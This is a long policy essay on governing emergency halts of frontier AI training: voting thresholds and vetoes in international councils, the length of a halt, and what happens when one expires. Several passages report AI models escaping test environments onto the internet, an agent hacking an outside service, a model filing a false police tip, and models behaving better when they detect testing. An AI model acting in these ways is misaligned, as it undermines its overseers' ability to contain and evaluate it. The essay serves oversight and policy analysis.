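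Temporary tax cuts are a better comparison in this respect, because the people with the most at stake are often rich and well organized. They usually want renewal, and Congress has routinely granted it. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argues that legislators can use an approaching expiry date to extract concessions from interest groups that fear losing a favorable law. AI companies would fear the renewal of a halt instead of its expiry, but legislators could bargain with them in the same way. Frequent votes would give members frequent chances to ask for donations as well as to review the evidence.

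There would also be pressure to renew a halt. A company that had fallen behind might quietly support a halt that stopped the leader, and an agency head would still fear being blamed for lifting one too soon. Whether the halt was renewed would probably depend on how frightened the public was, which could change between votes.

Legislators would need independent information about a halt at least as much as they did about surveillance. Intelligence agencies knew more than legislators about their surveillance and had an interest in continuing it, while AI companies would know the most about their own models and have an interest in resuming training. Inspectors should therefore test the models themselves and report to every member of the assembly, say two weeks before each vote. The assembly could vote separately on the largest training runs and on smaller ones, so that members who thought the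 halt too broad could vote to end only part of it. It should also keep these votes apart from other business, because a halt could otherwise lapse over an unrelated matter such as the appointment of an intelligence chief.

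## Who can block a renewal in an international council?

Opponents of a renewal in a national parliament usually have to win over dozens of members. An international council might have only 15 or 35 members, each a government, so a few refusals, or just one under some voting rules, can end a measure that most of the world supports.

### The arithmetic of blocking

Suppose a council has n members, all of whom vote, and a renewal needs k votes in favor. The renewal fails if it gets k − 1 votes or fewer, so the smallest blocking minority is n − (k − 1) = n − k + 1 members.

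| Share needed | Yes votes, 15 members | Blocking minority | Chance of passing | Yes votes, 35 members | Blocking minority | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 | 50% | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 60% | 9 | 7 | 30% | 21 | 15 | 16% |
| 70% | 11 | 5 | 6% | 25 | 11 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 2% | 28 | 8 | 0.03% |

The UN Security Council has 15 members, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a common model for proposed AI agencies, has 35.

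A proposal's chance of passing here is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass it, a measure from American sociologist James Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). Fifteen members can vote in 32,768 ways. If a renewal needs 12 votes, 576 of those combinations pass it, or just under 2%. This is also the chance of passing if every member decides by tossing a coin. The same 80% threshold is much harder to meet in a larger council, because getting at least 28 heads in 35 tosses is far less likely than getting at least 12 in 15.

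Coleman also proposed a measure of one member's power to prevent action, which *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) applies to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the EU. It is the share of the voting combinations that pass a proposal in which a given member could have defeated it by switching to no. In a council of 15, this share is 21% under a simple majority, 63% if 12 votes are necessary, and 100% under unanimity. A government with this power can ask for something in return for its vote, so a higher threshold lets more governments bargain in this way.

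An abstention has the same effect as a no vote unless the rule counts only votes cast. Under an 80% rule that counts only votes cast, if three of the 15 members abstain, ten of the other 12 must vote yes. Three opponents can then block the renewal, instead of the four needed when every member votes.

When votes are weighted, the opponents' share of the votes matters more than their number. The IMF gives more votes to countries that contribute more money, and its most important decisions need 85% of all votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block these decisions alone. If an AI council weighted votes by computing power, the United States could probably block a renewal even if it needed only a simple majority to pass.

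If a council gives some members a veto, any one of them can block a renewal. The Security Council needs nine votes in favor and none against from its five permanent members. Coleman calculated that only 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes pass, or 2.6%, counting a permanent member's abstention as a refusal. In practice the council can act when a permanent member abstains, so this figure is somewhat too low. Coleman also found that the original council of 11 members already had almost no power to act, and that adding members reduced that power further.

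### Why governments do not vote like coins

EU members decide on sanctions by unanimity, so any one government can block a renewal. They have still renewed their economic sanctions against Russia more than 20 times since 2014. If each of the 27 governments voted by coin toss, a renewal would pass about once in 134 million attempts.

Governments negotiate before they vote, rarely call a vote they expect to lose, and start from similar information and interests. If each of 15 members has an 80% chance of supporting a renewal, instead of 50%, the chance of getting at least 12 votes rises from 2% to 65%. Leech distinguishes voting power under the rules alone from voting power that accounts for how members actually behave, and Coleman's figures measure the first. They are useful for comparing rules before anyone knows what the votes will be about, but not for predicting a particular vote.

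Allies also vote together, so a council of 15 with strong alliances may in effect have only three or four independent voters. Suppose five members always vote as a bloc, and the bloc and each of the other ten members decide by coin toss. A renewal that needs 12 votes then passes almost 9% of the time, about five times as often as if all 15 voted independently, because one decision delivers five votes. The bloc can also defeat any renewal on its own, since the other members have only ten votes.

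### What European governments received for their votes

The EU has separate sanctions on sectors of Russia's economy, such as oil and banking, and on named people and companies. Until 2026 both needed unanimous renewal every six months, so each government had several chances a year to threaten to end them.

Hungary used these chances most. In January 2025 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up the renewal of the economic sanctions after Ukraine stopped Russian gas from crossing its territory. He agreed to the renewal when the European Commission promised in a statement to take up Hungary's energy supplies with Ukraine. In March Hungary wanted names removed from the list of sanctioned individuals, and the other governments dropped four people, including Russia's sports minister and a sister of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov.

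In June 2026 the EU renewed its economic sanctions on Russia for a full year for the first time, until 31 July 2027, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) attributes the longer renewal to a change of government in Hungary and says the six-month rule had given states critical of the sanctions a means of blackmail.

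Other governments soon used the same tactic. In early September Slovakia blocked a 12-month renewal of the individual list (Machová, *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko*, 2026). By 14 September France had joined it, and ambassadors could agree to extend the list for only one more week (Euronews, *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal*, 2026). France and Slovakia wanted Usmanov himself off the list, while Luxembourg supported removing another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman. Latvia opposed both removals.

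On 22 September the governments removed both men, a former university rector and a company from the list, and renewed the remaining 3,000-plus names for three years. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for Ireland, which chaired the talks, calling this a "difficult compromise". Belgium abstained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). In EU foreign policy an abstention does not prevent unanimity, so a government can let a decision pass without supporting it.

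The two removals apparently had little to do with the war. Meduza's *‘A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy’* (2026) reports that France received a pardon for one of its citizens convicted in Azerbaijan, and that Fridman was suing Luxembourg for a huge sum.

France could get so much because the renewal covered everyone on the list. A lapse would have lifted sanctions on thousands of people and companies, and most governments cared far more about preventing that than about keeping sanctions on Usmanov. If the governments had voted on each name separately, France could still have ended the sanctions on him, but it could not have put the rest at risk.

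In return for the removals, the other governments got fewer renewals. The old rule would have required six over the next three years, and a government could have threatened to block each one. People still on the list are no longer guaranteed a review of their cases every six months, though they can still go to the EU's courts.

### A freeze that no longer needs renewal

The most valuable asset at risk was about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. In late 2025, governments were discussing using this money to finance a loan to Ukraine. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that they worried one veto at a six-monthly renewal would force them to return the money to Russia.

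On 12 December 2025 they therefore used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to ban its transfer. The article allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. No single state can block a decision, because blocking one takes at least four states with over 35% of the population.

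*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* calls the ban temporary but gives it no end date. The ban lasts until Russia stops the war, pays enough reparations to rebuild Ukraine without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The European Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every year after. To wind it down, the Commission must propose an amendment and the Council must adopt it.

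Under the old rule, a single government could release the money by refusing to renew the freeze. It now needs a proposal from the Commission and the support of at least 14 other governments, so the Commission can keep the money frozen by not making a proposal. Russia may never meet the condition on reparations, so the money could stay frozen indefinitely.

The legal basis is open to dispute. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and goes beyond what Article 122 allows. In its regulation, the Council lists large economic costs, including more than €365 billion that governments spent on energy support between 2022 and 2024, and warns that Russia would use the money for further attacks. Those costs are real, but the EU had treated the same freeze as foreign policy for almost four years, which supports the critics' argument.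 Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reports that the Bank of Russia has challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court (case T-150/26). If the bank wins, the freeze under the ordinary sanctions still runs until July 2027, when every government would have a veto again.

Article 122 gave the majority another way to act when one state could block a renewal. An AI treaty would need either a similar fallback or a voting rule that gave no single state a veto.

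### The reverse veto at the Security Council

In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and set no end date, so ending the ban required a new resolution. Later in the decade France and Russia wanted to relax the ban, but the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to do so. The Council lifted it only in May 2003, after the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq and overthrown its government.

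The law professor David Caron called this power a "reverse veto". It lets one permanent member keep a measure in force when all the others want to end it. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, points out that a reverse veto can also prevent a measure from being adopted, because members hesitate to approve something they may never be able to undo.

One solution is a sunset clause, which shifts the power to decide whether a measure continues from the member that most wants it to the member that least wants it. In 2001, for example, the council limited certain sanctions on Liberia to one year. The United States could no longer keep such sanctions in force by vetoing their repeal, but any permanent member could end them by vetoing their renewal.

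The council's measures against North Korea show both effects. The sanctions on its weapons programs have no end date, but the panel of experts that investigated violations needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favor and China abstaining. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. Its mandate ended on 30 April, but the sanctions remained because the United States, among others, could veto their repeal. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

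Caron proposed letting a resolution set an easier voting rule for its own termination. Galbraith reports that Caron considered this lawful. A measure could then continue without a renewal vote, but no single permanent member could keep it in force forever.

### The Iran snapback of 2025

The Council used a different method for Iran in 2015. Iran had agreed with six major powers to limit its nuclear program, and in return the council would lift its sanctions. The United States wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, without risking a Russian or Chinese veto. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the question that the council would vote on:

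1. A state that takes part in the nuclear deal notifies the Council that Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the old sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not, the sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member could make the complaint and then veto the resolution in step 2. President Barack Obama told Americans, "America can trigger snapback on our own." Galbraith notes that the deal's separate dispute procedure should come first, so the minimum wait is about 65 days. The snapback would expire after ten years if nobody used it.

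The first attempt to restore the sanctions, in August 2020, failed. President Trump had withdrawn from the deal in 2018, but his administration argued that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president took no action. The Biden administration dropped the claim the next year.

France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, tried to use the power on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it expired. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted yes, nine members voted no and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months got the same result. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, according to the European reading.

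Both proposals were five votes short, so they would have failed even without a veto. If the Europeans had instead needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, Russia or China could have blocked it.

Iran, Russia and China say that the UN sanctions never legally returned. They argue that the Europeans broke their own commitments under the deal and did not properly complete its dispute procedure, so their complaint had no effect and Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The Europeans answer that they started the dispute procedure in 2020 and that Iran had gone far beyond the limits on its uranium. No court has the job of deciding between them. The EU restored its own sanctions within days, while Russia and China refused to recognize the UN sanctions.

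The snapback was designed to avoid the veto, but it could not make two permanent members enforce sanctions they considered invalid. The text also left room to argue about who could complain and what they had to do first. An automatic rule for AI should name someone to settle those questions within the 30 days.

### Who could end an AI halt

Suppose a 15-member AI council has to renew a halt on all frontier training runs. Three members are hosts, meaning that they have leading developers on their territory. A simple majority was enough to start the halt, but each renewal needs a larger share of the votes than the last, up to 80%.

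If all three hosts want the halt to end, they need five allies under a simple majority, four at 60%, two at 70% and one at 80%. They would know this from the start, so they could save their offers for the last vote. Ackerman wanted rising thresholds to help a minority that might suffer under an emergency, but in this council the thresholds would also help the governments with the most money and influence.

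Finding one ally should not be hard. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the Security Council. A host could offer an ally advanced chips or a new data centre. It could also, as in France's case, want something unrelated to the halt, or trade its vote for an exemption for its own company, much as European governments got two men removed from a list of thousands.

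The country with the leading company probably gains most from ending a halt, since its rivals can use the time to catch up. A country whose company is behind may want the halt to continue for the same reason. Countries without a frontier developer share the danger but get less of the profit, so they have less reason to end a halt early. They also lose less if it lasts too long, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to them.

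The hosts would have considerable power under any rule, because a council could hardly force the United States or China to keep its computers idle. A host that lost every vote might leave the treaty. It might also refuse to approve a halt that it could not later help to end. Galbraith makes this point about resolutions that are hard to undo.

### Changing the rule

A treaty could stop the threshold from rising so far, bar the hosts from voting, or count their votes separately. The table shows how many more states opponents would need to block the last renewal.

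| Rule for the last renewal | Votes needed | If all three hosts oppose it | If one host opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of all members | 12 of 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 60% of all members | 9 of 15 | 4 | 6 |
| 80%, hosts do not vote | 10 of 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 60%, hosts do not vote | 8 of 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Double majority | 2 of 3 hosts and 7 of 12 others | 0 | 1 other host, or 6 non-hosts |

The simplest change is to lower the final threshold. At 60%, three host states would need four allies instead of one to block a renewal, and buying four governments' votes would be harder to hide. But nine states without AI companies could then keep renewing a halt indefinitely. A fixed cap on the halt's total length would limit that risk.

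Recusal, which bars a state from voting on a matter in which it has an interest, has a precedent in Article 27 of the UN Charter. The article requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement. It does not require abstention in votes on sanctions or military force, where governments usually have more at stake. Recusal would suit an order against one company, because the company's host state is easy to identify. A general halt would affect chipmakers, cloud providers and their investors, so half the council might have an interest. Host states would also be reluctant to obey a halt they could not vote on.

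A double majority requires separate majorities of two groups. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, tightening the limits takes two-thirds of the parties voting, including majorities of both developing and developed countries. With a double majority in the AI council, no host could end the halt alone or with just a few small allies, but two hosts together always could. That may be a reasonable concession to get them to take part, since a halt that most hosts oppose would be very hard to enforce anyway. But the rule works badly with only two hosts, because a majority would require both. If the treaty counted only the United States and China as hosts, each could veto a renewal, as each permanent member of the Security Council can veto its resolutions.

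For an order against one company, a 60% vote that excludes the company's host government seems the best of these rules. For a general halt, the double majority is better if at least three governments qualify as hosts, and a 60% vote of all members is better if only two do.

The treaty could instead let an expert finding end the halt without a vote. Galbraith describes how the Security Council did this in 1999, when it imposed sanctions on the Taliban that were to end once the UN Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden. Resolution 2231 also ended the earlier sanctions on Iran when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken certain steps. An AI halt might end when inspectors certified that a developer had closed the route by which its model escaped.

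Galbraith observes that whoever controls such a trigger has little bargaining power under a strict standard and more under a flexible one. Inspectors can test a standard such as "the model can no longer reach outside computers", while "training is safe" would let them negotiate with the company and its government over almost anything. Governments would also lobby over who became an inspector, but they would have to do so before anyone knew which company the inspectors would investigate.

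The inspectors' mandate should last as long as the halt, without separate renewal. Otherwise a host that could not block the renewal of the halt might still block the renewal of the inspectors' mandate, as Russia did with investigators in 2024.

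## How long should an emergency halt of AI training last?

Inspectors have to find the route by which a model escaped, test the model and check the repair before they can certify that the developer has closed the route. In 2026, outside reviews of AI models have mostly taken about three months. A two-week halt can preserve evidence and give an assembly time to meet, but it will usually end before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. A halt of four or five months allows time for an investigation and a repair, and is too long for a company to just do other work until it ends.

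### How long training takes

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

The research group Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated the maximum useful length of a training run. Training software gets about 3 times more efficient each year, and chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. Together, these gains increase the effective computation a company can get from a fixed budget by about 0.38% for each day it delays starting its run.

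Waiting a day also leaves one less day for training before the deadline. A company planning a 100-day run would lose 1% of its training time and should start at once, while one planning a 400-day run would lose only 0.25% and would do better to start later. The gain from waiting equals the loss for a run of about 261 days, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Large training runs in 2024, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, took up to about 90 days. If runs have kept getting longer at the same rate, the longest now take around seven months. They could be much shorter, because a company can speed up a run by using more chips.

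Companies publish less about how long the later stages take, but a law on halts has to cover them. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 applied to reinforcement learning, while the delay Anthropic announced in November applies to pretraining. An order that named only one of these stages would let a developer continue with the other.

New models appear more often than the length of a training run suggests, because companies work on several at once. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 on the market in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists its successor, Fable 5.1, by mid-September. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only one American company has to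 stop, it could therefore lose much of its lead in 60 days.

AI capabilities are also growing quickly. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 129 days as of April. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A three-month investigation may therefore report on a model that its developer has already replaced.

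### How long it takes to find out whether a model is dangerous

Someone first has to notice that something went wrong. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know until Anthropic told them, according to AP's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Australia's government says OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026).

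Both figures combine the time to detect an incident with the time to report it. A legal duty to report within days would shorten only the reporting time. Detection alone can take even longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in one of its automatic filters for eleven months.

After that, investigators have three separate jobs, and a halt may be long enough for one but not the others.

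**Reproducing the incident** means working out what the model did and making it happen again under controlled conditions. This can require a huge search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company's scan found four models that had reached the open internet during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. This explains the incident but doesn't show what the same model would do in other circumstances.

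**Testing the model** is meant to answer that broader question. To be 95% confident that a model escapes in fewer than one of every 10,000 attempts, inspectors need about 30,000 independent tests with no escapes. At 500 tests a day, a rate chosen for illustration, that takes 60 days. If the model escapes once, the testing starts again after a repair. The result covers only the kinds of situation the inspectors thought to test. A model may also behave better if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own assessment.

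**Developing a fix** comes last, and the first attempt may fail. After its models reached outside systems, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they run (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). OpenAI improved its security after its agent hacked Hugging Face in July, but its agents got out again in September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn 2026) reports that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. A halt needs to last long enough to test the fix as well as build it.

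METR's reviews in 2026 give some idea of how long outside reviews take. METR (2026) took 29 days to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one model. The pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies and took longer. In the autumn METR published two reviews of Anthropic's claims about its models as of 15 July: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

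| What METR examined | Starting date | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February, date of Anthropic's report | 12 March | 29 |
| Rogue AI agents at four companies | 16 February, start of the assessment | 19 May | 92 |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's models | 15 July, date of the claims | 20 October | 97 |
| Automated AI research at Anthropic | 15 July, date of the claims | 5 November | 113 |

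The autumn reviews came out 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published its summer report on 14 August, though not all of those days were spent on the reviews. The October review was also fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

Better access to companies' systems should shorten future reviews. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). An agency could save several weeks by placing inspectors inside companies before any emergency.

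But more access won't always produce a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Legislators voting on a halt would have seen the conclusions without much of the reasoning.

### What a developer can do during a halt

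A halted company can resume training from its last saved checkpoint, so the obvious expense is its idle chips. If it rents 100,000 chips at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour each, the halt costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over two weeks. It can reduce this cost by using the chips to serve customers. Unless the order forbids it, the company can also prepare data, run small experiments, improve its methods and order more chips.

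A developer can continue some training during a pause, as OpenAI did in August. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but it continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It paused partly because tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities. Epoch AI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the top of its capabilities index by 16 September, so the pause did not delay that model for long.

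Anthropic's delay is longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Its CEO, Amodei, called the delay "very substantial". Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

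In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continues. Eli Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Lifland's group expects this to achieve more than the six weeks if the company keeps it up. The group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait applies to each new model and keeps it out of the work that would produce the next one, whereas the six weeks happen once. For the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants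 the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work.

These numbers are medians of wide distributions, from a group that expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically and would like a much longer pause. If research speeds up less than the group expects, the 14-day wait would achieve less. The comparison still suggests that legislators should decide what a halt covers before they debate its length, because a 60-day ban on pretraining alone might slow a company less than a 14-day ban on using its newest model for research.

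### Four halts compared

Suppose the agency halts a 100-day training run on its 40th day, and a 90-day investigation starts at once. Without the halt, the company would finish the model 60 days later. The table counts days from the order and assumes that the company resumes from its saved checkpoint. Both lengths are illustrative, although 90 days is close to METR's record.

| Length of halt | Company finishes the model | State of the investigation when training resumes |
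|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 74 | 76 days to go |
| 60 days | Day 120 | 30 days to go |
| 150 days | Day 210 | Finished 60 days earlier |
| 365 days | Day 425 | Finished 275 days earlier |

The 14-day halt delays the model, but the company still finishes it 16 days before the investigators report. A developer can easily wait out a halt this short, but it is useful for securing logs, checking whether copies of the model are still running elsewhere and arranging a confirmation vote.

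After 60 days the investigators still have no finding, but they will report when the company has 30 days of training left. A report at that point may be soon enough if the model is dangerous only after release, but not if it escaped during training, because the company would run it for another month without knowing whether it could escape again.

Only the two longer halts give investigators time to reach a finding before training resumes. The 150-day halt leaves 60 days after the finding to build and test a repair. The 365-day halt leaves 275, which is hard to justify if the investigators clear the model on day 90. A year might suit a danger that affects every frontier model, but the agency should have to explain why it needs that long.

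Long halts delay a model by less than their full length. At Epoch AI's rates of progress, after about 93 days the company would do better to abandon the saved run and start again with newer methods and chips. It would then finish on about day 198 under the 150-day halt and day 386 under the 365-day halt. These estimates are closer to a best case for the company, because they assume that it can buy the chips and that its research continues at the normal pace.

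A company that has not started its training run may lose nothing from a halt. If it planned to begin on day 60 of a 60-day halt, it can spend the halt preparing data and then start on schedule. Officials should therefore ask developers for their training plans before choosing a length. They should also check those plans against orders for chips and electricity, since a company could invent an early start date to make a halt look more expensive.

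The dates of votes should also depend on when the investigators will report. In the hypothetical law with a renewal vote on day 74, the assembly would have to decide 16 days before the investigators reported on day 90. A vote on day 104 would give members two weeks to study the report. If the halt is capped at 180 days, that would leave 76 days for a repair.

### Whether progress speeds up after a halt

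One objection to a long halt is that companies will save up improvements and use them all at once. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that software efficiency grows by a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. After a year's halt, a company could in principle start a training run effectively several times larger than the one it had to stop.

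People call this stored-up potential an overhang. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that an overhang could make a pause backfire, because capabilities would jump when the pause ended and leave less time to react. That same year, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no good examples.

The two are not in direct conflict. Progress could be unusually fast for a few months after a halt and still leave AI less advanced than it would have been without one. The halt would then have delayed AI, but developers would have skipped some intermediate models that might have revealed a problem while it was still small.

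Companies probably also could not save up a full year of improvements, because they need large runs to learn which methods work at scale and might order fewer chips if they did not know when they could use them. Nobody has observed a halt across the whole frontier. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence about its effects, because most of each company's research continued and its rivals did not stop. The risk of a jump seems small after 60 days and considerably larger after a year, especially if the halt does not restrict research or chip purchases.

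### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month. The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. If the labs would not pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

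The letter gave a purpose for the pause but no reason for making it six months. It did not estimate how long the protocols would take to write or explain why labs should be able to meet them by September. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little.

No leading lab adopted the pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI might therefore have been able to wait out much of a six-month ban on larger models while improving its existing ones.

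By 2026 some companies were slowing down voluntarily, but people still disagreed about a general pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, and thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If he is right, an emergency halt of 60 or 150 days could at most deal with a particular incident and buy some time.

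### Ending a halt at a milestone instead of a date

An agency that sets an end date when the halt begins has to guess how long the investigation and repair will take, at the point when it knows least about them. A halt can instead end when the developer reaches a stated milestone, such as a repair that inspectors have tested. A developer that finishes the repair in 30 days can then resume training on day 30, so it has a reason to assign its best engineers to the problem instead of preparing data and waiting.

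OpenAI used both methods in 2026. In August it set a two-week pause on some of its training, and by late September it was dealing with another escape. Its second pause had no end date, and OpenAI promised to end it only when it had more safeguards. This supports milestones only weakly, because OpenAI might have missed the same flaw even if it had worked longer in August.

Amodei wants to apply the idea more widely. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. A fast-moving company would then reach the next checkpoint sooner. A halt with a fixed end date would end on that date even if a model had become twice as capable since the legislature chose it.

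Lifland doubts that anyone can apply such thresholds well yet. He expects disputed judgment calls to be unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but he would still give the government the power to make them. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure without deciding whether a model is safe.

METR's November review supports his doubts. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On that evidence, a halt meant to last until the risk was low could have ended, but one meant to last until the models were clearly below the threshold would have continued.

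The milestone for an emergency halt should therefore concern the incident that caused the halt. Inspectors might have to recreate the conditions of the escape, along with variations they keep secret from the developer, and run a fixed number of trials without another escape. The secret variations make it harder for the developer to pass by fixing only the flaw that inspectors already knew about. Passing would not prove that the model is safe in general, but separate rules can deal with its other risks.

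A halt with no end date could last for years, as international standstill orders have. Based on the evidence from 2026, a reasonable limit for a halt after a single incident is about 150 days, with a report due by day 90. The halt should end as soon as the developer passes the test, so a developer that passes on day 40 could resume training 110 days early. The limit should be shorter if embedded inspectors work faster than METR could from outside, and an agency that wants a longer halt should have to show which part of the investigation or repair needs the extra time.

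## What should happen when an AI training halt expires?

A halt can expire before the legislature has decided whether training should resume. The inspectors may be late, the repair may have failed its test, or legislators may disagree despite a clear report. They have to choose what happens by default at expiry long before anyone knows which of these will occur. They can let training resume without limits, let it resume under milder limits than the halt, or keep the halt in force until the developer shows that its model is safe.

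### Training resumes

A halt forbids something that was legal the day before, so its supporters should have to keep winning votes for it. If they cannot win the votes of 51 of 100 members after five months and an investigation, they have probably not made their case. If training resumes and new evidence turns up, the agency can order another halt.

Most public opponents of a halt reject any slowing of AI, so the default closest to their view is that training resumes when the halt expires. Kumar (2026) rejects slowing AI in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*. President Trump warns that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that some technology executives also bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure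 safety on their own.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the worry about rivals more precise. It models a verified pause between the United States and China. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a country that secretly resumed training would reach the frozen frontier. In one example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. This is a strong argument against a halt of several years, but a much weaker one against a halt of 150 days, after which catching up would still take more than ten months if the time shrinks at a steady rate.

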